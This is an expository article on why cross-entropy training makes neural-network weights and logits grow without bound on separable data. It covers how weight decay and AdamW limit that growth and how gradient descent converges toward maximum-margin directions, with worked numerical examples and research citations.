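# Why cross-entropy training makes weights and logits grow without bound, and how weight decay limits the growth

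## Logits, cross-entropy and weight decay

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the animal in a photograph or the next word in a sentence. Most neural network classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, a number that is large when the network gives little probability to the correct answers in its training data. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower this loss by producing larger and larger outputs, and the weights behind those outputs grow as well. Engineers commonly add weight decay, which counters this growth by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. The balance between the two affects both how large the trained network's weights are and which of many possible solutions the network reaches.

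### From an input to a loss

In a small classifier, a hidden layer first turns the input into a list of numbers h, the activations. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and, in the common ReLU design, replaces a negative result with zero. An output matrix W, which has one row per class, then multiplies h to give one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z = Wh. (Many classifiers also add a constant, the bias, to each logit.) In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues trained a fully connected network to add numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network had two hidden layers of 200 units and 113 possible answers, so its output matrix held 22,600 weights.

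A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

q_j = e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

If a model gives three classes the logits (2, 0, 0), their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1. These sum to 9.39, so the probabilities are 0.7870, 0.1065 and 0.1065. The cross-entropy loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the first class is correct, the loss here is −log 0.787 = 0.24. The loss on a training set is the average over its examples.

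A network that spreads its probability evenly over K classes has a loss of log K, which is 1.10 for three classes. Confident mistakes have a higher loss, with no upper limit. The loss can approach zero but never reaches it, because softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly 1.

Squared error, the usual loss for predicting quantities, penalizes an output for going past its target, whereas cross-entropy sets no target value for a logit. Fleuret's lecture slides *Cross-entropy loss* compare two outputs for an example whose target is (1, 0, 0). The output (2, −1, −1) ranks the correct class first and (0, 1, 1) ranks it last. Both miss the target by 1 in every entry, so they have the same squared error. If the same numbers are logits, the cross-entropy is 0.09 for the first output and 1.86 for the second.

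### Gaps, margins and norms

Adding the same number c to every logit, called a common shift, multiplies every exponential by e^c. This factor cancels in the division, so the probabilities do not change. For example, the logits (2, 0, 0), (7, 5, 5) and (0, −2, −2) all give the same probabilities and the same loss. Any useful measure of confidence therefore has to compare logits, because the size of a single logit is uninformative without the others.

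The logit gap is the correct class's logit minus a wrong class's logit. In the example, both gaps are 2. Exponentiating a gap gives the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, so the correct class is e² ≈ 7.39 times as probable as either wrong class.

The logit margin compares the correct class, t, with all its rivals at once:

m = z_t − log Σ_(j≠t) e^(z_j)

The second term is the log-sum-exp of the wrong logits, a smooth stand-in for their maximum. In the example it is log(1 + 1) = 0.69, so the margin is 2 − 0.69 = 1.31. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(z_t) gives q_t = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the loss becomes

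L = log(1 + e^(−m))

With m = 1.31, the loss is again 0.24. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) uses the margin in this sense. Its advantage is that a single number determines each example's loss exactly, however many classes there are.

The literature also uses "margin" for the smallest logit gap, which is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, as in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a section of an online textbook. The two definitions agree when there are two classes, but with more classes the logit margin is lower than the smallest gap, by at most the logarithm of the number of wrong classes. For example, if the logits are (0.5, 0, 0) and the first class is correct, both gaps are positive, so the classifier picks the right class, but the logit margin is −0.19 and the correct class has a probability of only 0.45. The difference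 can be large when there are many classes. If 50,000 wrong classes have equal logits, the correct logit must exceed them by 10.8 before the correct class's probability reaches one half.

The weight norm, which measures the size of the weights, is the square root of the sum of their squares. It covers the whole network unless a particular matrix is named.

### The gradient

To train a network, an algorithm needs the gradient, the list of slopes that tells how fast the loss changes with each quantity it depends on. The slopes with respect to the logits come first. Written out in logits, the loss is

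L = log Σ_k e^(z_k) − z_t

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_j is e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k), which is q_j again. The second term contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. Let p stand for the target probabilities, 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Then

∂L/∂z_j = q_j − p_j

or, in the textbook's phrase, "prediction minus observation". For logits (2, 0, 0) the gradient is (−0.2130, 0.1065, 0.1065). Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the first logit up and the other two down.

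The three entries sum to zero because the predicted probabilities and the targets each sum to 1. Their sum is also the slope of the loss when all logits rise together, which is zero because a common shift does not change the loss.

The entry for the correct class is −(1 − q_t), which equals −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)). Its size is 0.21 at a margin of 1.31, about 0.007 at a margin of 5 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. It shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, but in exact arithmetic it never reaches zero.

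Since z = Wh, the chain rule gives (q_j − p_j)h as the gradient for row j of the output matrix W. Applying the chain rule one step further back gives the gradient for the hidden layer's weights.

### Gradient descent and the L2 penalty

Gradient descent updates each weight w by subtracting a small multiple of the slope of the loss L with respect to w, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set.

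Suppose the hidden layer has two units with activations h = (1, 2), and the rows of W are (0, 1), (2, −1) and (0, 0), so the logits are (2, 0, 0) as before. With η = 0.1 and h held fixed, a single step on W moves the logits to about (2.11, −0.05, −0.05). The loss falls from 0.24 to 0.21, and the norm of W rises from 2.449 to 2.468.

An L2 penalty charges for that rise. It adds (λ/2) times the squared weight norm to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since the slope of (λ/2)w² is λw, the gradient step becomes

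w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w

The right-hand side describes weight decay, which multiplies each weight by a factor slightly below 1 and then takes the ordinary step. So for plain gradient descent, the L2 penalty and weight decay are the same procedure. With λ = 0.1 in the example, the factor is 0.99. The correct logit now rises to 2.09 instead of 2.11, and the norm of W falls slightly, to 2.443. The norm can fall while the correct logit rises because decay also shrinks the second row of W, (2, −1), whose two contributions to the logits cancel for this input.

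Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* includes a small experiment with 200 weights and 300 noisy training examples. After 50 passes through the data, the weight norm was about 2.0 without a penalty and about 1.2 with λ = 1/3. The second norm was below the 1.4 of the weights that generated the data, but that model still predicted new data better than the one trained without a penalty. However, the experiment was a regression with squared error, where the loss has a minimum at finite weights even without a penalty, so the penalty only had to move that minimum.

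### Why Adam needs a separate decay step

Few modern networks are trained with plain gradient descent. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It moves the weight by η times the first average, divided by the sum of the square root of the second and a tiny constant ε. As long as ε is negligible, multiplying every gradient by the same positive number leaves the steps unchanged, and a weight seldom moves by much more than η at a time. This affects how large logits become late in training.

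Adam's division by gradient size breaks the equivalence between an L2 penalty and weight decay. Adding the penalty to the loss puts its gradient, λw, into Adam's running averages, and Adam then divides it by the typical gradient size of that weight. If two weights both equal 1 but have typical gradient sizes of 1 and 0.1, then with λ = 0.01 the penalty pulls the second towards zero about ten times as fast as the first.

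Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no L2 coefficient reproduces weight decay for any optimiser that rescales different weights' gradients differently. They therefore kept the penalty out of the gradient. Adam processes only the gradient of the loss, and a separate operation shrinks all weights by the same fraction. This is decoupled weight decay, and Adam with decoupled decay is called AdamW. They also derived the equivalent penalty for the simplified case where Adam's divisors never change. It multiplies each squared weight by that weight's divisor, so the later division cancels and every weight shrinks at the same rate. Real divisors change at every step, so this equivalence helps intuition but does not describe AdamW exactly.

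On image classification, Loshchilov and Hutter measured a 15% relative reduction in test error when they replaced Adam's L2 penalty with decoupled decay. In *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the test error of Adam with an L2 penalty rose steeply once λ exceeded about 0.05, while AdamW still worked nearly as well at 0.5. They trace this to the same division, which amplifies the penalty wherever the loss gradients are small. Loss gradients are normally small once the network has fitted its training set.

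AdamW also treats the largest weights differently from an L2 penalty. An Adam step moves a weight by at most about η, while decay removes ηλ times the weight, so the two can balance only if the weight's magnitude is at most about 1/λ. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes AdamW as minimising the original loss with every weight confined between −1/λ and 1/λ, but notes that nobody can yet prove that training converges to that solution.

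Published values of λ are hard to compare for two reasons. Papers and software libraries often use "weight decay" to mean an L2 penalty inside Adam, which is the method AdamW replaced. They also scale λ in different ways. Loshchilov and Hutter's basic formula multiplies the weights by 1 − λ at each step, whereas the PyTorch library multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (*Source code for torch.optim.adamw*). With PyTorch's defaults, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, each step removes one part in 100,000 of each weight, and a weight with no other updates would take about 69,000 steps to halve. Experiments on small networks often use far stronger decay. Barron and colleagues set λ = 1 at the same learning rate for a network that learned addition modulo 31, so a weight with no other updates would halve in about 700 steps.

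Once a network classifies every training example correctly, all logit gaps are positive and training accuracy cannot improve. But the gradient on every example is still small rather than zero, and larger gaps still lower the loss. Multiplying the output matrix by any number above 1 enlarges every gap without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues found that after their networks reached 100% training accuracy, the updates mostly scaled up the logits in this way.

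## Why the loss has no finite minimum once the data are fitted

Training data are separable for a given model if some setting of its weights classifies every example correctly, making every logit gap positive. On separable data, the cross-entropy loss has no minimum at finite weights, so for any setting of the weights, another gives a lower loss.

### The scaling argument

In terms of the logit gaps g_j = z_t − z_j, the loss on an example is

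L = log(1 + Σ_(j≠t) e^(−g_j))

Multiplying all the logits by a number c above 1 turns each gap g_j into c·g_j. If g_j is positive, e^(−c·g_j) is smaller than e^(−g_j), so that term in the sum shrinks. When all gaps are positive on all examples, every term shrinks and the loss falls on every example. The loss approaches zero as c grows without limit, but it is positive at any finite c.

Doubling the earlier example's logits from (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0) lowers the loss from about 0.24 to 0.036, and doubling them again to (8, 0, 0) lowers it to 0.0007.

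Weights that misclassify an example cannot be the minimum either. A wrong or tied prediction has at least one gap of zero or less, so the sum in the formula is at least 1 and the loss on that example is at least log 2, about 0.69. The average loss over n examples is therefore at least 0.69/n, and weights that separate the data can achieve a lower average if their logits are large enough. Lyu and Li (2019) use the same bound in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* to conclude that a network classifies every example correctly if its losses on all examples add up to less than log 2.

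Scaling up the logits lowers the loss whenever the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit, even if the logit margin (the correct logit minus the log-sum-exp of the others) is negative. For example, if the logits are (0.5, 0, 0) and the first class is correct, the margin is negative, but doubling the logits lowers the loss from 0.79 to 0.55.

Statisticians have long known this for linear models with two classes. Minimising cross-entropy for such a model is logistic regression, which seeks the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) treats it as well known that this estimate exists for non-separable data but not for linearly separable data.

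The same reasoning rules out local minima among weights that separate the data. The slope of an example's loss with respect to c, measured at c = 1, is

dL/dc = −Σ_(j≠t) q_j·g_j

where q_j is the probability of wrong class j. For (2, 0, 0) the slope is −0.43. It is negative whenever all gaps are positive, so at separating weights there is always a downhill direction, and gradient descent in exact arithmetic has nowhere to stop.

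### Weight scale as an inverse temperature

A linear classifier multiplies its logits by c when its weight matrix grows by c. In a deep network every layer contributes. The ReLU function passes a positive factor straight through, since ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x), so multiplying both layers of a two-layer network without biases by c gives

(cW₂) ReLU(cW₁x) = c² W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive constant c multiplies its logits by c^L. Lyu and Li note that fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers.

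The deeper the network, the more its logits grow when its weights grow. If every weight grows by 10%, the logits of a three-layer network grow by a third, while those of a twenty-layer network grow to almost seven times their size. Increasing the weights by just 26% doubles the logits of a three-layer network.

Logits are sometimes divided by a temperature before softmax is applied. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the leading class. In a homogeneous network of degree L, multiplying all weights by c has the same effect as dividing the temperature by c^L. Changing the weight norm without changing the direction of the weight vector therefore changes the network's confidence but not the class it predicts. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) describes weight decay as a control on this temperature.

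Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show how the weight norm affects the loss of a two-class linear model. The model's score is the weight norm times the example's signed distance from the decision boundary. An example at distance 1 on the correct side has a loss of 0.31 if the norm is 1 and about 0.00005 if the norm is 10. On the wrong side, the losses are 1.31 and 10. Correctly classified examples therefore contribute much of the loss only when the norm is small. If a network classifies every training example correctly, increasing the norm shrinks its entire training loss toward zero.

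### Why hidden activations grow too

Gradient descent spreads the growth across all L layers, although multiplying the output matrix alone by c^L would change the logits as much as multiplying every layer by c. In a bias-free ReLU network, multiplying any one layer's weights by c multiplies the logits by c. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor is therefore the same for every layer and equals −Σ q_j·g_j averaged over the examples.

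By the chain rule, this slope is also the sum, over the layer's weights, of each weight times its gradient. Under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a layer's squared norm changes at −2 times that sum. Hence, for every layer l,

d‖W_l‖²/dt = 2 × the average over examples of Σ_(j≠t) q_j·g_j

The right-hand side does not depend on l, so the difference between any two layers' squared norms stays constant. Once the network fits its training data, the right-hand side is positive, so the norms of all layers grow together.

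Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this conservation law for any differentiable loss. They also proved a finer version, in which the squared norm of each hidden unit's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant. For two-layer ReLU networks without biases, *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) found no conserved quantities beyond the known ones. The known laws fix only differences between squared norms, so the overall norm can still grow.

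As weights grow, layers that start unequal become closer in relative size. For example, suppose a network has a single hidden unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, so the difference of their squares is 3. If training raises the product of the two weights from 2 to 100, they end at about 9.93 and 10.08. The difference of their squares is still 3, but the outgoing weight is now less than 2% larger than the incoming one.

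Hidden activations also grow, because they are proportional to the weights that produce them. Suppose the layers of a three-layer network have equal weight norms, and the weights grow without changing direction until the logits are eight times as large. Each layer's weights have then doubled. The first hidden layer's activations have also doubled, and the second's have quadrupled, so the input to the output matrix has grown more than the matrix itself.

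Du and colleagues tested the balance on a three-layer ReLU network with 1,000 training examples. In one run, the layers' squared norms started at about 0.1 each and reached 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68 after 10,000 steps. In another, they started at roughly 10, 1 and 0.1 and ended at 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The experiment is evidence that layers stay balanced while they grow, but it doesn't test whether growth continues forever, because the loss was squared error.

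Real training takes finite steps, so the law holds only approximately. Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, shows that each step changes the difference between two adjacent layers' squared norms by exactly η² times the difference between their squared gradient norms. The single step without decay worked out earlier added 0.089 to the squared norm of W, of which 0.085 came from the term that all layers share and only about 0.003 from the finite step size.

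Momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step, breaks the law more severely. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) found that a two-layer ReLU network without biases has no conserved function under the momentum version of gradient flow. The proof of the law does not cover Adam either, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately. Most networks in practice are trained with one of these methods, so we can't expect them to be exactly balanced. But the slope of the loss is still equal for all layers, because this equality is a property of the network and not of the optimiser, so every layer's gradient still favours growth.

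### What biases change

If a network has biases, scaling every parameter by the same factor can change its predictions. Suppose a two-layer network's weights contribute (2, 0) to the logits of two classes and its output biases contribute (0, 3). The logits are (2, 3), so the network predicts the second class. Doubling every parameter quadruples the weights' contribution to (8, 0) but only doubles the biases' contribution to (0, 6). The logits are then (8, 6), so the network predicts the first class.

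The remedy is to scale the biases at a different rate. If the weights and hidden biases are multiplied by c and the output biases by c², all logits are again multiplied by c². Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) call such networks quasi-homogeneous in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*. An even simpler choice for the scaling argument is to multiply only the output layer's weights and biases by c. This works for any classifier that ends in a linear layer, whatever comes before it, including normalisation layers. The argument therefore requires only separable data and an output layer whose weights can grow freely, rather than a homogeneous network.

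The conservation law also holds for networks with biases, because a hidden unit's bias acts as one more incoming weight, attached to an input that always equals 1. Du and colleagues note that their results extend to this case.

The lack of a finite minimum does not by itself prove that training sends the weights to infinity. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* that it does for a wide class of nearly homogeneous networks, including those with biases, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and GELU or SiLU activations, two smooth relatives of ReLU. The proof covers two-class problems with the loss e^(−g), which cross-entropy resembles when the gap g is large. It applies once the training loss falls below a threshold, which is lower for networks that are further from homogeneous. It does not cover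 networks with normalisation layers or softmax attention, which most language models use.

Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At a fixed learning rate, the loss was still falling after 10,000 passes through the data. When they raised the learning rate as the loss shrank, the loss was below 10^(−800) after 9,000 passes. The loss kept falling whether or not the networks had biases.

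### Data the model cannot separate

The argument fails if some gap has to stay negative, because scaling up the logits then makes a mistake more expensive. The simplest case is a single input that appears many times with conflicting labels. Suppose there are two classes and the input has the first label 90% of the time. The model must give all the copies the same logits, so its average loss is

L = −0.9 log q₁ − 0.1 log q₂

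The gradient with respect to the first logit, averaged over the copies, is q₁ − 0.9. It is zero when q₁ = 0.9, which corresponds to a logit gap of log 9, about 2.2. The loss is 0.33 there and higher on both sides, at 0.41 for a gap of 1, 0.45 for a gap of 4.4 and 1.0 for a gap of 10.

With more than two classes, such a conflict fixes only some of the gaps. If a third class never occurs with this input, its target probability is zero, and training pushes its logit down without end. With the first two logits at their best gap and the third equal to the second, the loss is 0.42. Lowering the third logit brings the loss closer to 0.33 without reaching it. This input has a finite optimum only if every class has some share of its labels. Label smoothing, which Galloway and colleagues group with weight decay as a way of regularising a network's outputs, meets this condition by replacing targets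 of 0 and 1 with less extreme ones. With targets of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the best gap between the first logit and each of the others is log 18, or 2.9.

Data can also be non-separable because the model is too simple. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) analysed this case for linear models with two classes in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*. If the classes overlap so much that every weight direction misclassifies some example, then enlarging the weights in any direction eventually raises the loss, and the loss has a single finite minimum.

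A dataset can also be only partly separable. Suppose a linear model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Some examples have the input (1, 0) and labels split 90/10 in favor of the first label. The rest have the input (0, 1) and always the first label. The logit gap is w₁ on the first group and w₂ on the second. During training, w₁ converges to log 9, while w₂ grows without bound. Ji and Telgarsky proved that every dataset divides in this way into a part with a finite optimum and a separable part, either of which may be empty. The weight norm stays bounded only if the separable part is empty, so a few contradictory labels are not enough to stop the growth.

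Wrong labels may not stop a deep network from fitting its training data. If two photographs differ in even a few pixels, a large enough network can give them different labels. Lyu and Li point to earlier findings that convolutional networks easily fit training images with random labels. For such networks, data with wrong labels are still separable, so the loss still has no finite minimum. The exceptions are inputs that have different labels but are identical, or that the network cannot tell apart. Text has many of these, since the same opening words can continue in several ways.

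### Losses that can reach zero

The argument also fails for squared error, because scaling up the outputs of a network that already fits the data doesn't reduce the loss. If the target is (1, 0, 0), an output of (1, 0, 0) has zero loss and zero gradient, and doubling it to (2, 0, 0) raises the loss to 1.

A loss can also stop the growth without setting a target. The hinge loss of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, is max(1 − g, 0) for two classes with a gap of g. It sets no upper limit on the gap, but once the gap reaches 1, the loss is exactly zero and its gradient vanishes, whereas the cross-entropy gradient never does.

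Even squared error does not bound the weights. Du and colleagues observe that multiplying one layer by a large number and dividing the next by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so weights of any size can reach the minimum. The conservation law explains why gradient flow does not drift in that direction.

Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, compared cross-entropy with squared error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had 2.1 million parameters and used predictive coding, a training method in which the hidden activations settle over several steps before the weights change. Cacioli trained ten networks with each loss for 25 passes through the data, using AdamW with the same settings and matching random seeds. The logit vector's length averaged 11.52 under cross-entropy and 0.78 under squared error, a ratio of about 15. Accuracy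 was nearly the same, at 78.5% with cross-entropy and 79.0% with squared error.

The squared-error figure is close to 1, the length of a target vector with a single 1. The ratio of 15 probably overstates the difference in confidence, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the length of the logit vector but not the probabilities. The logit margin, as Cacioli calls it, differed less, at 2.69 against 0.49. The study covers one small architecture and one dataset, and it measured the logits at the end of a short run. It supports the prediction that cross-entropy leads to much larger logits at equal accuracy, but it cannot show whether they would have kept growing.

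## How fast the weights grow and in which direction

A model with a single weight shows how fast the growth is. Suppose the training set has one example and its logit gap equals the weight w, so the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)). The slope of this loss is −1/(1 + e^w), so under gradient flow the weight grows at the rate

dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w)

If w starts at zero, the solution is

w + e^w = t + 1

Once w is large, e^w makes up almost all of the left-hand side, so w is close to log t. The weight is about 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. It has no upper limit, but doubling it requires squaring the training time. The loss is close to e^(−w), so it falls roughly as 1/t.

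For gradient descent with small steps, t is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight reaches 6.9 after about 10,000 steps and 13.8 after about 10 million.

### The maximum-margin direction

When a model has several weights, their growth also has a direction. Take a linear model with two classes, and flip the sign of every input from the second class, so that the logit gap on each example is w·x. The maximum-margin direction makes the smallest distance between an example and the decision boundary, w·x/‖w‖, as large as possible. It is also the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every example a gap of at least 1:

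ŵ = the w that minimises ‖w‖² subject to w·x_n ≥ 1 for every example n

A support vector machine without tolerance for errors computes the same vector. The smallest distance it achieves is 1/‖ŵ‖.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on cross-entropy finds this direction, although the loss contains no term for the margin. (A vanishingly small L2 penalty leads to the same direction.) For any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any sufficiently small fixed learning rate, the weights follow

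w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and for the exceptions it grows no faster than log log t. The term ŵ log t therefore eventually dominates, and the weights' direction converges to that of ŵ. For almost all datasets, the gap between the two directions shrinks like 1/log t. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so it becomes tiny long before the weights' direction gets close to that of ŵ.

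The proof starts from the gradient late in training, when each example contributes its input multiplied by roughly e^(−gap). As the weights lengthen, all gaps grow in proportion, and the examples with the smallest gap, the support vectors, come to dominate the gradient. If one example has a gap of 10 and another a gap of 20, the second contributes about 22,000 times less. The weights accumulate these gradients, so their direction approaches a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. In that limit, all support vectors have the same gap and every other example has a larger one. Together with the non-negative coefficients, these conditions identify ŵ.

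### A worked example

Take two examples, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 2), and add up their losses. Their gaps are w₁ and 2w₂, so the shortest vector that makes both at least 1 is ŵ = (1, 0.5). Each weight affects only one example, so the single-weight calculation applies to each separately. Starting from zero, gradient flow gives

w₁ + e^(w₁) = t + 1

2w₂ + e^(2w₂) = 4t + 1

| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ | Smallest distance | Loss |
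|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 1.48 | 0.561 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 4.15 | 0.60 | 0.857 | 0.00126 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 7.60 | 0.55 | 0.876 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹² | 27.63 | 14.51 | 0.525 | 0.885 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |
| Limit | ∞ | ∞ | 0.5 | 0.894 | 0 |

At first w₂ grows twice as fast as w₁ because x₂ is the longer input. The gap for x₂ therefore becomes larger than the gap for x₁, so the gradient from x₂ shrinks and w₁ eventually grows larger than w₂.

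For large t, the weights are close to (log t, 0.5 log t + 0.69). The constant 0.69 is the remainder ρ from the theorem. It does not shrink as t grows, and its share of the total falls only as 1/log t. At t = 1,000 the gradient already points almost exactly along (1, 0.5), but the weights still include the earlier updates.

Adding a third example at (3, 1) would not change the limit, because its gap under ŵ is 3.5, well above the required 1. At the weights reached by t = 1,000, its gap would be about 25 and its coefficient in the gradient would be about 10⁻¹¹, compared with 0.001 for x₁ and 0.00025 for x₂.

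### More than two classes

With K classes, a linear model has one weight vector w_k per class. Soudry and colleagues proved that for almost all separable datasets each of them follows w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t plus a bounded remainder. The vectors ŵ_k together minimise

Σ_k ‖w_k‖² subject to w_y·x ≥ w_k·x + 1 for every example x with correct class y and every wrong class k

The smallest logit gap therefore grows like log t, whatever the number of classes.

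They tested this prediction on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum and a constant learning rate. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, the norm of the last layer rose from 13.6 to 27.5, roughly in line with logarithmic growth. The validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

Growing weights can raise the validation loss and lower the validation error at the same time. If the limiting direction misclassifies a validation image, that image has a negative gap, and its loss rises in proportion to log t. However, the late growth did little for accuracy in this experiment. After 400 passes, the training error was 0.07% and the validation error was 9.1%. Training for ten times as long lowered the validation error by only 0.2 percentage points.

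### Deep homogeneous networks

In a homogeneous network of degree L, the logit gaps scale with the L-th power of the weight norm ‖θ‖, where θ is the vector of all the weights. A fair comparison of weight directions therefore has to use the normalised margin, which is the smallest gap divided by ‖θ‖^L.

Lyu and Li proved that under gradient flow a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is correct. For the loss e^(−g), where g is the gap, the smoothed version is

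log(1/ℒ) / ‖θ‖^L

with ℒ the sum of the losses. The number log(1/ℒ) is a smooth stand-in for the smallest gap, and the difference between the two margins vanishes as the weights grow. They extended the result to cross-entropy with any number of classes.

The movement of the weights has an outward part, along their current direction, and a sideways part, which changes that direction. Outward movement lengthens the weights but cannot lower the smoothed margin, because the gaps grow at least in proportion to ‖θ‖^L. Sideways movement also lowers the loss, but without lengthening the weights. The smoothed margin therefore rises whenever the direction changes.

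Lyu and Li also derived the rates of growth:

‖θ‖ grows like (log t)^(1/L), and the loss falls like 1/(t (log t)^(2 − 2/L))

These are the rates of the linear model when L = 1. In a deeper network the logits still grow roughly like log t, so the weight norm of a three-layer network rises by only about 26% between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000. The loss falls slightly faster than 1/t because larger weights in one layer amplify the gradients of the others.

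Lyu and Li left open whether the direction of the weights converges. They constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever, so a proof of convergence needed some further property of neural networks. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) showed that standard layers, including ReLU, convolution and max-pooling, belong to a class of functions that rules out this circling. For two-class homogeneous networks built from these layers, the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so the direction converges, and so does each example's normalised gap.

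Their proof excludes biases and skip connections, but they observed the gaps converging on CIFAR images in a DenseNet, which has both. This suggests that the behaviour extends beyond the theorem.

### A stationary point need not be the largest margin

For a linear model, the limiting direction has the largest possible margin. For deep networks, Lyu and Li proved only that the limit satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the margin problem, which is to find the smallest weight norm that gives every example a gap of at least 1. At a KKT point, no small change to the weights reduces the norm to first order while keeping every gap at least 1. This is enough to identify the best solution for a linear model, because its margin problem is convex, but a deep network's margin problem can have many stationary points of different quality.

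*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) describes a very small network whose weights end up pointing in a poor direction. It has two hidden ReLU units and is trained on two examples, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both from the same class. Suppose unit 1 starts active on both examples, with a positive outgoing weight, and unit 2 starts active on neither. Unit 2 then outputs zero on both examples and receives no gradient, so its weights never change. Unit 1 has to fit both examples alone, and its incoming weights turn towards (0, 1), the only direction that gives both the same positive output.

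This solution is inefficient because each example extends only 1/4 in that direction. To give both examples a gap of 1, unit 1 needs incoming weights (0, 2) and an outgoing weight of 2, for a squared norm of 8. If each unit handled one example instead, a squared norm of about 3.9 would be enough, and the normalised margin would be 0.26 instead of 0.125.

Vardi and colleagues proved that the limit in this example is not even a local optimum, because arbitrarily small changes that bring unit 2 into use would reduce the norm. Standard random initialisation produces this starting condition with a fixed positive probability. Moving the two inputs closer to opposite directions can make the gap between the limit and the best solution arbitrarily large.

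In fully connected networks without nonlinearities, gradient flow reaches the global optimum of the margin-maximisation problem at any depth. In a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, it reaches at least a local optimum if every hidden unit has a non-zero input on every training example. In deeper networks, this condition does not guarantee even a local optimum. So although gradient flow increases the smoothed normalised margin of a deep network throughout late training, the final margin may be far below the largest the network could achieve.

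### How the optimiser changes the margin

A gradient step lowers the loss faster than any other step of the same Euclidean length, which is why gradient descent favours the Euclidean margin. Other optimisers limit their steps in other ways, and in theory each favours a different margin.

Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so its steps have a fixed size in the maximum-coordinate norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry. Suppose the only training example has input (2, 1) and both weights start at zero. The gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent moves in that direction, while sign descent raises both weights equally and moves along (1, 1). Dividing the gap by the Euclidean norm of the weights gives 2.24 for (2, 1) and 2.12 for (1, 1). Dividing it by the largest weight instead gives 2.5 and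 3, so (1, 1) now has the larger value.

Sign descent also removes the slowdown, because its steps do not shrink with the gradient. In the single-weight model with a learning rate of 0.001, it reaches w = 6.9 after 6,900 steps and w = 13.8 after 13,800. Gradient descent at the same learning rate needs about a million steps to reach 6.9 and about a billion to reach 13.8. Logarithmic growth therefore results from using gradient descent on cross-entropy, and an optimiser that rescales its gradients can make the weights grow in proportion to the number of steps.

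Adam resembles sign descent when gradients change slowly and the small constant ε in its denominator is negligible. Zhang, Zou and Cao proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) that Adam without ε reaches the largest maximum-coordinate margin of a two-class linear model. Under the conditions of their theorem, it does so in polynomial time if the learning rate falls like t^(−a) with a below 1. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis extended the result to several classes in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025).

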